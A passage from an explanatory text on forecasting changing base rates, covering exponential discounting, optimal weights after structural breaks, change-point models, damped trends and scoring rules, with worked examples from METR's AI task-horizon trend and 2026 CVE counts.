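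The method also allows for differences between cases other than age. When Fernandes includes matches played in England, with a separate factor for home advantage, the expected number of goals is 64% higher at home. Both sets of matches then help to estimate one drifting rate, so the reference class need not be narrowed to games in Glasgow.

### Rates near the limits and changes in speed

A random walk has no limits, but a rate can't go below 0 or above 1. The normal approximation causes little error when the rate is near the middle of its range and the forecast is for the near future. In the running example, the 90% interval extends below zero after 28 years. With a lower rate this happens sooner. Fernandes describes the same problem with 28-day counts of purse snatchings in the Hyde Park area of Chicago from 1968 to 1973. The central forecast from the normal model was positive, but the interval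 around it soon included negative numbers of crimes. Taking square roots of the counts before fitting the model worked much better, and so did a model designed for counts.

The size of the noise also depends on the rate. A yes-or-no observation has a standard deviation of 0.4 at a rate of 20%, but 0.14 at 2%. If the typical step stays at 2 points, the half-life falls from 14 years to 5. If the step shrinks in proportion to the rate, to 0.2 points, the half-life rises to 48 years. Proportional steps seem more plausible for a rare event, since a single 2-point fall would take a 2% rate to zero.

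A forecaster can get proportional steps by letting the logarithm of the rate wander. This keeps the rate above zero, but the expected rate rises over time because equal steps up and down on a logarithmic scale raise the average, as Fernandes notes of an earlier Poisson model of this kind. With typical steps of 10%, the expected rate would be 28% higher after fifty years, even though a rise and a fall are equally likely each year. The Harvey–Fernandes rule keeps the average constant, but most individual paths sink towards zero. In Fernandes's simulations, rates with λ below 0.8 eventually died out in series of more than 100 periods. These problems don't affect a forecast for next year much, but they make any of these models a doubtful basis for a forecast fifty years ahead.

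Assuming that the rate always drifts at the same speed can cause problems even in forecasts for next year. In the basic model, the gain and the variance depend on V, W and the length of the record, not on the observations. Ten surprising years in a row will therefore move the estimate but not change the stated uncertainty. If a rate is stable for decades and then moves quickly, a single λ will be too low for the stable period and too high for the period of rapid change.

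Petris and colleagues recommend checking the forecast errors. If the model is right, each error divided by its expected size should look like an independent draw from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Errors from forecasting zeros and ones can't follow a normal curve, but a forecaster can still look for patterns in them. Several errors in a row with the same sign suggest that the rate is moving faster than W allows, or that its steps have a preferred direction, which produces a steady trend.

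One remedy is to let λ vary. Hill and Rodrigues describe a rule that sets λ each period to 1 minus the squared forecast error divided by a measure of the error's expected variance, though their tests favoured limiting the uncertainty instead. Under this rule, a large forecast error makes the filter discount older data more heavily, but a single freak observation can do the same. Another approach, which Fernandes credits to Kitagawa, replaces the normal distribution for the yearly steps with one that has heavier tails. Most steps are then tiny and a few are very large, so the model can follow both slow drift and abrupt change, but it requires much more computation.

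A forecaster who knows the date of a change can give it a separate term in the model, without making the whole filter more responsive. Fernandes studies the monthly number of van drivers killed on British roads from 1969 to 1984. The seat-belt law was introduced in January 1983, and the model's separate term for it estimates a 24% fall in deaths. The model keeps λ at 0.934 a month for the gradual drift before and after the law.

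## Sudden breaks and whether to drop the cases before them

A forecaster who knows the date of a break can drop the cases before it. This works well for American bank failures, which nearly stopped once federal deposit insurance took effect in 1934. In the hundred-year record, however, dropping the cases before year 80 leaves only 20. The jump from 10% to 30% is not very large compared with the noise in so small a sample, so giving the older years a little weight might reduce sampling error by more than it adds drift error.

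### The best weights at a known break

Pesaran and colleagues derive the weights that minimise the expected squared error after one break. Suppose the record has T_b cases before the break and n cases after it, and the rate changed by d times the standard deviation of one observation. Let A be the total weight on the older cases. All the older cases are out of date by the same amount, so the only reason to prefer one split of A over another is sampling error, which is smallest when they share A equally. For the same reason, the newer cases should share the remaining 1 − A equally. In units of the noise variance, the expected squared error of the estimate is then

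A²d² + A²/T_b + (1 − A)²/n

The term A²d² is the drift part, and the rest is sampling error. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

A/(1 − A) = T_b / [n(1 + T_b d²)]

Each older case should therefore get 1/(1 + T_b d²) times the weight of a newer one. Within each period, age makes no difference.

In the hundred-year record, the rate jumped by 20 points, and an observation at a rate of 30% has a standard deviation of about 46 points, so d is about 0.44. With 80 older years, T_b d² is about 15, and each older year gets about one-sixteenth the weight of a newer one. Together the 80 older years count as much as 4.9 newer years, or about a fifth of the total weight, and the estimate is 26%. If the rate did jump by 20 points, these weights give a typical error of 9.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the 20-year window and 10.0 for exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95.

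A longer history before the break would hardly change this, because more old data makes the estimate of the old rate more precise without bringing it closer to the new rate. As T_b grows, the combined value of the older cases approaches that of 1/d² newer cases, or 5.25 in this example. Another 800 years at the old rate would raise it only from 4.9 to 5.2. For bank failures, the limit is close to zero. Even if annual failures after 1934 had a standard deviation of 50, the drop of about 1,100 in annual failures would make d about 22, and all the years before deposit insurance would together be worth about one five-hundredth of a later year.

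The calculation treats the noise as constant, although yes-or-no observations vary less at a rate of 10% than at 30%. Pesaran and colleagues' version for unequal noise raises the older years' share of the weight only from 19.8% to 20.3%. The direction of the jump matters more. If the rate had fallen from 30% to 10%, the recent observations would be less noisy than the older ones, and the older years would keep less than 10% of the weight.

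Pesaran and colleagues also compare several methods on a record of 100 observations with a break after the 95th. The table shows each method's expected squared error in forecasting the next observation, as a fraction of the error from weighting all 100 equally.

| Method | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.901 | 0.610 | 0.258 |
| Best single window | 0.939 | 0.622 | 0.259 |
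| Cases after the break only | 0.971 | 0.628 | 0.260 |
| Exponential forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 0.973 | 0.924 | 0.872 |

When the break is large, dropping the older cases is almost as good as using the best weights, which give those cases only 5% of the total weight. Exponential forgetting does badly because it keeps 77% of the weight on cases from before the break, regardless of the break's size. For a small break (d = 0.5), the best weights give the 95 older cases 43% of the total, and dropping them loses most of the possible improvement. The figures for small breaks look close together partly because they include the noise in the next observation, which no weighting can reduce. If we count only the error in the estimated rate, the best weights at d = 0.5 cut the squared error by 52% compared with equal weighting, while using only the five newest cases cuts it by 15%.

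### How far back a window should reach

The "best single window" in the table comes from an earlier idea in Pesaran and Timmermann's *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006), which showed that the best window for forecasting after a break often starts before it. The window should include more of the older cases if the break is small, if few cases have followed it, or if observations became noisier at the break. Altansukh and Osborn likewise note that a short record after a break can justify keeping some older cases even when the forecaster has dated the break accurately.

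For the hundred-year record, the best window is 23 years long, three years longer than the period since the break, and gives an estimate of 27%. A window gives each older year either full weight or none, so it can't use 80 years that are each worth one-sixteenth of a recent one. If the jump were less than about 8 points, with the same noise, the best window would be the whole record.

With more than one break, an old case can deserve more weight than a recent one. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, 100 observations have breaks after the 30th and the 60th. The rate was 0.5 noise standard deviations below its current level in the first period and 1.5 above it in the second. Their formulas give each of the oldest 30 cases about 1.2 times the weight of a case from the current period, and each of the middle 30 about 0.4 times. The oldest cases pull the estimate down and the middle ones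 pull it up, so the errors nearly cancel. A forecaster would need to know the sizes of both breaks quite well to rely on this.

### Breaks of uncertain size and date

Even with a single break, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the jump, d. In the hundred-year record, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 11 points if the noise is the same throughout. If the true jump were one standard error smaller than the observed one, the best weights would give the older years about half of the total weight, and the estimate would be 20%. If it were one standard error larger, the older years would get 9% of the weight, and the estimate would be 28%.

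The date of a break is often uncertain too. Pesaran and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for each of several types of break and estimated both the date and the size from the data. With 100 observations and a break of d = 0.5 after the 95th, the theoretically optimal weights produced 1.022 times the error of equal weighting, and using only the cases after the estimated break produced 1.039 times the error. Both methods did worse than ignoring the break. At d = 2, the break was much easier to find, and the ratios fell to 0.320 and 0.319.

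Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, calculate how large a break has to be before dropping the older cases improves the forecast. If the forecaster knows the date, the critical size is one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. For a simple average with constant noise, this means

d = √(1/n + 1/T_b)

which is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, in units of the noise. When the forecaster has to estimate the date, the critical size rises to as much as three standard deviations, because some of the cases in the new sample may come from before the break, and some from after it may be missing.

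In the hundred-year record, the critical jump is about 11 points if the date of the break is known and could be as high as 34 points if it isn't. A true jump of 20 points would justify dropping the first 80 years if, say, a new law had taken effect in year 80, but might not if the forecaster had picked year 80 by looking for the point where the record seemed to change.

Boot and Pick turn this into a test. A conventional test for a break at a known date checks whether the rate changed at all. It divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, squares the result and compares it with 3.84. Boot and Pick test whether the rate changed by more than the critical size, which raises the threshold to 7.00. For the hundred-year record, the squared value is 3.0 if the noise is measured from the last 20 years and 5.3 if measured from the whole record. With the second measure, a forecaster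 could conclude that the rate had changed and still lack good evidence that dropping the older cases would help.

Boot and Pick applied their test for breaks at unknown dates to a large database of macroeconomic and financial series. They found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Forecasts that responded only to those breaks were substantially more accurate on average than forecasts that responded to every break the standard test detected. Breaks should be even harder to establish in a short yes-or-no record of a rare event, which usually has far fewer observations than these economic series.

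Boot and Pick (2019) show in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, a revision of the same paper, that using the best weights amounts to taking a weighted average of two forecasts, one from the full record and one from only the cases after the break. In the hundred-year example, the estimate of 26% puts a quarter of the weight on the full record's 14% and the rest on the later 30%. This average is more accurate than the post-break forecast in a wide range of situations, but less accurate than the full-record forecast if the break is small and its date is unclear.

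Another solution for a break of unknown date, from Pesaran and colleagues, is to average the best weights over every possible date. If all dates are equally likely and the record is long, the weight on case t out of T is roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), with ln T used for the newest case. The weights rise smoothly towards the present even though the rate changed all at once, because a more recent case is more likely to come from after the break. For the hundred-year record, these weights give an estimate of 20%.

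Knowing roughly when the break happened helps a great deal. If the forecaster knows only that it came in the last quarter of the record but not in the last two years, the same method gives 29%. In the simulations with a break after the 95th observation, knowing this reduced the error relative to equal weighting from 0.953 to 0.912 at d = 0.5, and from 0.775 to 0.473 at d = 2. Pesaran and colleagues also show mathematically that in a long record, uncertainty about the break's date affects the weights more than uncertainty about its size. When they forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly, and weights averaged over possible dates improved most on equal weighting.

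### Models that expect resets

All these methods deal with a break that has already happened. A forecaster can instead assume from the start that the rate may reset at any time. The Dynamic Belief Model, which researchers use to describe how people learn about changing odds, is a simple version of this approach. From one case to the next, the rate stays the same with probability 1 − h. With probability h, a new rate replaces it, drawn from a fixed starting distribution independently of the old rate.

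Between cases, the forecaster therefore mixes the current belief, with weight 1 − h, and the starting belief, with weight h. If h is 2%, the current estimate is 30% and the starting average is 50%, the forecast for the next case is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 50%, or 30.4%. When the outcome arrives, the forecaster updates the mixture using Bayes' rule.

*Devaluation of Unchosen Options* applies the model to a task in which people choose repeatedly among several options and tend to stay with one even when others are equally good. The model fit their choices better than a rival explanation in which people learn more from good news than from bad. In the model, belief about an untried option drifts back towards the starting belief, so someone who starts out pessimistic has less and less reason to switch. This is evidence about how people learn, and a base rate in the world may not behave the same way.

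Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, also assume that each new rate is unrelated to the last, but they keep track of the run length, the number of cases since the latest break. For every possible run length, the forecaster stores its probability and the number of events in that run. The overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for each run length, weighted by these probabilities. The chance of a break can depend on how long the current run has lasted. If that chance is always h, the assumptions are the same as in the Dynamic Belief Model.

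For example, suppose only two run lengths are plausible at the end of the hundred-year record. Either the current run began 20 years ago and contains 6 events, or the rate has never changed and the run contains all 14. If the two were equally likely beforehand, and Laplace's prior applies to each new rate, the record is about 2.3 times as likely under the shorter run, so the probabilities become 70% and 30%. Laplace's rule gives a forecast of 31.8% for the shorter run and 14.7% for the longer one. Weighting these forecasts by their probabilities gives 26.7%.

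Suppose the event happens in year 101, and h is 2%. The forecaster multiplies each run's probability by the chance of the event under that run, then divides by the total, 0.267, to make the probabilities sum to 1. That gives 83% and 17%. The forecaster then moves 2% of the probability to a run length of zero, in case the rate resets before year 102.

| Run | Probability before | Chance of the event | Product | Probability after | Forecast for year 102 |
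|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began 20 years ago | 70% | 31.8% | 0.223 | 82% | 34.8% |
| Began 100 years ago | 30% | 14.7% | 0.044 | 16% | 15.5% |
| Begins in year 102 | – | – | – | 2% | 50.0% |

The new combined forecast is 32.0%. Without the event in year 101, it would have been 25.4%. Exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95 responds less to an event, with its forecast rising from 22.9% to 26.8%, because it only adds the new case to the average. In the change-point model, the event also makes the shorter run more probable, which reduces the influence of the first 80 years.

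The speed of discounting therefore depends on the evidence. In a long stable period, the longest runs gain probability and old cases keep nearly full weight. A series of surprising outcomes shifts probability to short runs, and older cases lose weight within a few years. With a fixed λ or the basic random-walk model, the weights depend only on age.

Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the probability that an old case belongs to the current run is multiplied by 1 − h for each year between the case and the forecast. With h = 2%, it halves in about 34 years. These probabilities resemble the weights in exponential forgetting, but the data can then raise or lower them.

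Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average changes abruptly between rock layers. The estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched the abrupt changes, and the stated uncertainty rose immediately afterwards, as it should when little relevant data remains. They also applied the method to British coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, setting the chance of a break, h, in advance at 1 in 1,000 each week, or about one break every 19 years. A forecaster with a short record also has to choose h in advance or learn it from very few breaks.

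The number of possible run lengths grows as the record gets longer, but the forecaster can discard the least likely ones, for example those whose combined probability is below 1 in 10,000. *BLAST* (2025) adapts the procedure to streams of images.

The starting distribution needs to be chosen as carefully as h. In the worked example, Laplace's prior gives any new rate an implausibly high average of 50%. This raises the forecast for year 102 by less than half a percentage point, because the chance of a reset is only 2% a year. The effect is much larger for distant years. The chance of at least one reset in the next fifty years is 64%, so the forecast moves most of the way to 50%.

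Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, use the past breaks in a record to estimate how large new ones are likely to be and how long each period between breaks will last. Their forecasts then allow for further breaks before the date being forecast. This method forecast US Treasury bill rates more accurately than the alternatives they tried. The hundred-year record has at most one clear break, so a forecaster would have to base most assumptions about future breaks on other reference classes.

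## Steady trends, which discounting follows too late

Under a steady trend, a case is out of date in proportion to its age, whereas after a single break, all the cases from before it are equally out of date. A weighted average of past cases therefore lags behind the current rate under a steady trend, whichever discount factor or window the forecaster chooses.

### How far an average falls behind

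Suppose the rate rises by b each period. A case of age j comes from a time when the rate was jb lower than it is now, so the average is too low by b times the average age of the evidence. For exponential forgetting in a long record, that average age is λ/(1 − λ). The rate also rises by b in each of the h periods before the forecast comes due, which gives

shortfall = b(λ/(1 − λ) + h)

With λ = 0.9, the average age is 9 years. If the rate rises by one percentage point a year, the forecast is 10 points too low for next year and 19 points too low for ten years ahead. If the rate falls by one point a year, the forecast is too high by the same amounts. For a rolling window of n periods, the average age is (n − 1)/2.

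By the EPA's figures, the annual number of heat waves rises by roughly 0.07 each year. With λ = 0.95, the forecast for next year lags by 20 years of that increase, or about 1.5 heat waves, so it would be around 4.5 when the true figure is near 6.

Averages do even worse when a count grows by a constant percentage. If it multiplies by g each year, exponential forgetting forecasts this share of next year's true figure:

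(1 − λ) / (g − λ)

A count that doubles every two years has g = √2, or about 1.41. With λ = 0.9, the forecast is 19% of the true figure. Faster discounting, with λ = 0.5, raises this to 55%, but even a forecaster who used only the latest year would reach just 71%.

### The best window under a linear trend

A shorter window reduces the lag but increases sampling error. For a forecast one period ahead, a window of n periods lags by b(n + 1)/2. If each observation has variance σ² around the true rate, then

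expected squared error = σ²/n + b²(n + 1)²/4

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n²(n + 1) = 2σ²/b². Unless the window is very short, n + 1 is close to n, so

n ≈ (2σ²/b²)^(1/3)

For a yes-or-no event with σ = 0.4 and a rate that rises by half a percentage point a year (b = 0.005), the best window is about 23 years. Because of the cube root, doubling the slope shortens it only to about 15 years.

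Exponential forgetting does no better or worse than a window under a linear trend. The lag depends only on the average age of the evidence, which is the same for both when they have the same effective sample size. The best discount factor is 0.917, a half-life of eight years, and it has the same typical error as the 23-year window.

The alternative is to estimate the slope and extend it. The next table compares averages with straight lines fitted by least squares, assuming the half-point trend held throughout the years used. All figures are in percentage points and refer to next year's rate.

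| Method | Sampling error | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-year average | 11.5 | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| 23-year average | 8.3 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| 46-year average | 5.9 | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| 100-year average | 4.0 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Line through 23 years | 17.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Line through 100 years | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

A fitted line has no lag, but its forecast has about four times the sampling variance of an average over the same years, because the slope is uncertain too. In this example, the line forecasts better than the best average only after about 62 years of steady trend. With a short or noisy record, a forecaster who is sure that the rate is rising may still do better with an average, even knowing it is too low.

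### A rate with its own slope

When the base rate follows a steady trend with slope b, the average forecast error of exponential forgetting settles at b/(1 − λ) instead of zero. If forecasts with λ = 0.9 have been 10 points too low on average, a forecaster can infer that the base rate is rising by about one point a year.

Holt's method, from the 1957 memorandum, makes this correction continuously. The forecaster keeps two running estimates, the current level m and the slope s, and the forecast for the next period is m + s. When the observation y arrives, the forecaster uses the error e to update both:

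e = y − (m + s)

m ← m + s + Ke

s ← s + Ge

K is the share of the error that goes into the level, as in the Kalman filter, and G is a smaller share that goes into the slope. The forecast for h periods ahead is m + hs.

For example, suppose the level is 30 events a year and the slope is 2, so the forecast is 32. If 37 events occur, the error is 5. With K = 0.2 and G = 0.02, the level becomes 33 and the slope 2.1. The forecast for the following year is 35.1, which is 1.1 higher than if 32 events had occurred. The forecast for ten years ahead is 54, which is 2 higher, because the increase in the slope is multiplied by ten.

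In the matching probability model, the rate has a slope that changes by its own random steps. When the slope drifts, the oldest cases gradually become less useful for estimating it, so a forecaster who adopts a trend model still has to decide how fast to discount. If the slope never changed, those cases would remain useful, and the best G would shrink towards zero as evidence accumulated.

Shortening the record reduces the precision of an estimated slope more than that of an average. With evenly spaced observations, halving the number of years raises the standard error of an average by a factor of 1.4 and that of a slope by about 2.8. The forecast can also depend mainly on the choice of starting year, as straight lines fitted to different parts of the hundred-year record show.

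| Years used | Slope (points a year) | Forecast for next year | Forecast for fifty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.19 | 24% | 33% |
| Last 60 | 0.44 | 30% | 52% |
| Last 40 | 0.75 | 35% | 72% |
| Last 20 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The steep slope in the last 40 years comes entirely from the jump at year 80. Even if the trend were real, the forecast of 72% would have a standard error of about 39 points.

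### Overshooting and damping

Extrapolated trends often go too far, partly because a rate must stay between 0% and 100%. The line through the last 40 years would pass 100% in under 90 years. Fitting the trend to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), keeps the forecast between 0 and 1, but the forecast can still rise much too quickly.

When a rate changes steeply enough to prompt someone to fit a trend model, some of that steepness is likely due to chance. The cause of a rise may also weaken. For instance, if wastewater disposal caused Oklahoma's earthquakes, their number would rise only as long as operators kept increasing the disposal.

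Gardner and his colleague Ed McKenzie proposed a remedy in 1985, which is to let the slope fade. Each period's rise is only a fraction φ of the one before, so the forecast becomes

forecast = m + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)s

The update equations likewise use φs in place of s. Setting φ = 1 gives Holt's method, and setting φ = 0 gives exponential forgetting without a trend. For values in between, the total forecast rise cannot exceed φ/(1 − φ) times the current slope.

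With φ = 0.9, a level of 33 and a slope of 2.1, the forecast for next year is 34.9, against 35.1 without damping. The forecast for ten years ahead is 45 instead of 54, and for fifty years ahead it is 52 instead of 138. Damping therefore has little effect on forecasts that a forecaster can check soon, but a large effect on those that take decades to check. If the trend continues at full strength, a damped forecast falls behind it.

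### The time horizons of AI models

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown at a fairly constant percentage rate, so any average of past values would be far too low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up since 2024.

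The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours over the twenty months to November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours over the same period. Public models reached up to 27 hours, on a changed set of tasks.

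The long-run trend's forecast of 7 hours was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. Damping the trend with φ = 0.95 a month would have increased the error by lowering the forecast to just over 3 hours. Most of the error came from the choice of slope, which depends heavily on when the record starts. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years, using both its original 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The last two columns of the table show what a one-hour horizon would grow to in twenty months at each doubling time.

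| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Implied horizon, original tasks | Implied horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 48 hours | 117 hours |

The fits include models released after March 2025, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Still, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 multiplies the implied horizon by more than five on the original tasks and by more than thirteen on the revised ones. Starting in 2023 with the revised tasks gives the horizon closest to 27 hours, but there was no obvious reason to choose that date in advance.

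Early models strongly influence the fit to the whole record. On the revised tasks, the fit relies on only three models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), whose horizons METR carried over from the original tasks. Dropping them leaves a much shorter record. On the original tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days, which overlaps most of the interval for the whole record, 162 to 223 days. On the revised tasks, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is better evidence that growth accelerated, although the result depends on the choice of tasks.

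Slopes over a single year are even less stable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours on the original tasks. By the end of the year, METR's fit to models since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figures for both 2024 and 2025.

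*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made in January 2026 and revised seven weeks later. In January the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours.

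By late November the highest published figure was 27 hours, much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her revision. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 had been 5.3 to 66 hours, so that one result was weak evidence about the slope. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the revision, because Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the earlier set, and she doubted that METR could find enough long tasks to measure that performance.

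### When the measuring scale changes

Changing the tasks can alter both the level and the slope of the trend. A rise from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months means a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6. If growth had doubled the figure every 3.6 months throughout and ended at 27 hours, the starting point would have been about 34 minutes. That is possible if the new tasks are harder for their length, so that the same models score lower on them.

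The January revision, for example, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Together, such changes made the measured trend since 2023 about 20% faster, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who combines old and new measurements without rescoring the old models may mistake a change in the measurement scale for a change in the speed of progress.

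Long tasks are also hard to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates too (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

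These errors affect the trend's slope less than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

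The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data and finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI quite well overall, but with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If some doublings of task length are easier than others, the doubling time would change as models moved along the scale, even if they improved steadily. A recent start date would then give better forecasts of the horizon, even if the underlying progress had not accelerated.

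METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, because the record shows no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would imply very different ceilings. For the same reasons, a forecaster can't estimate from this record how much to damp the trend. A series that began in 2019 also can't show whether technology in general has accelerated over the centuries.

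A forecaster with no good reason to prefer one start date can use several slopes, or check which start dates would have worked best in the past. For example, giving equal weight to the seven-month and 3.6-month growth rates implies a horizon of about 18 hours after twenty months, which is still too low but proportionally closer than the forecast from either rate alone.

### Recorded software vulnerabilities in 2026

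A trend can also steepen after the forecast. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many software flaws will be added to the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Its 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 too low. Its range for 2025 was 41,000 to 50,000, and DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the count came in near the top of that range.

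FIRST used a new statistical model to forecast the number of CVEs in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 59,427 and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible", according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The count for 2025 was at most about 50,000 and earlier years were lower, so any weighted average of past years would have been well below the median forecast.

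The forecast was soon too low. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026), a member of FIRST's forecasting team, reported 6,420 more vulnerabilities than expected by the end of April, an excess of 46%, which puts the actual count at about 20,300. He compared this count with a February forecast of 43,757 for the year, which is much lower than the published median, and raised the forecast for the year to 65,632. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, also gives a revised total of roughly 66,000, only about 11% above the published median.

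By mid-November the list had gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Gamblin's revised forecast implied about 5,700 new entries a month from May onwards, but the actual average was more than 12,000. The new forecast was too low by at least a third, even though the forecasters had already seen four months of unusually high counts.

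Part of the reason is that the increase wasn't a steady trend. According to SecurityBrief, a trade news site, the researchers behind the revision attributed it to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a general decline in software quality. They cited AI-assisted discovery, a 449% rise in security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a 3,119% rise in activity by VulnCheck, a security firm that assigns entries to previously unlisted flaws. Gamblin traced nearly all of the early excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. Such changes resemble breaks, and a slope fitted to earlier years is little help in predicting them.

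The February interval was a better guide than the median. Its upper limit was almost four times its lower limit, which allowed for much faster growth than in previous years. At the average pace from May to mid-November, the year would end with about 118,000 vulnerabilities, almost exactly at that upper limit.

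## Choosing the discount rate from the record

The formula linking δ to λ gives the best discount factor for a rate that wanders at a known speed, but forecasters seldom know the speed. They can instead ask which discount factor would have forecast the record best so far. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a short list of discount factors, including λ = 1 for no discounting.
2. For each one, forecast every past year using only the data from earlier years.
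3. Score each forecast against what happened.
4. Add up the scores and compare the totals.

The list of half-lives to try can be quite coarse, because assuming half or twice the true drift adds little to the error. Half-lives of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, which correspond to λ from 0.871 to 0.991, are close enough together for most yearly records.

The squared score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower totals are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, so higher totals are better. In the hundred-year record, λ = 0.95 gives a forecast of 22.9% for year 101 and the full record gives 14%. If the event happens, λ = 0.95 does better, with a squared score of 0.59 against 0.74 and a log score of −1.47 against −1.97. If it doesn't, the full record does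 better, with a squared score of 0.02 against 0.05 and a log score of −0.15 against −0.26.

The log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A 20-year window with no events gives a forecast of zero, and if the event then happens, the log score is minus infinity. A forecaster who uses the log score should therefore add a few virtual observations to every estimate.

The scored forecasts should also have the same time horizon as the forecast that is needed. A discount factor that works well for next year may follow short-lived changes that will have faded in ten years. But a hundred-year record contains at most ten separate ten-year periods, so it provides much less evidence for choosing λ for long-range forecasts.

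### Probabilities for discount factors

The log score has a Bayesian interpretation. Multiplying together the probabilities that a discount factor gave to each year's outcome gives the probability of the whole record under that discount factor, known as its marginal likelihood. The total log score is the logarithm of this product. A forecaster who starts with a prior probability for each candidate can therefore update it:

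new probability of λ ∝ prior probability of λ × e^(total log score)

In the example, an event in year 101 would multiply the odds favoring λ = 0.95 over no discounting by 0.229/0.14, or 1.64. A year without an event would multiply them by 0.90. Even if the two forecasts stayed this far apart and the true rate were 30%, the odds would take about 32 years on average to go from 1:1 to 10:1.

The probabilities for different discount factors change slowly, so averaging the candidates' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, is usually better than picking the most probable candidate. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026) do something similar with rolling windows in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*. To detect changes in a stream of data, they combine predictions from windows of several lengths, giving more weight to the lengths that have recently predicted best.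 After a change, short windows predict well first, and longer ones overtake them as new data accumulate.

### How easily the wrong discount factor wins

Each forecast uses only earlier data, so a discount factor's score can't benefit from fitting the year being forecast. However, the forecaster chooses the factor with the best total after seeing all the totals, and that factor may have scored best by chance. The next table shows the expected total squared score for years 21 to 100 of the hundred-year record, first if the rate was always 14%, then if it jumped from 10% to 30% after year 80.

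| λ | Constant rate | Rate jumped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.83 | 10.40 |
| 0.95 | 9.93 | 10.21 |
| 0.90 | 10.16 | 10.29 |

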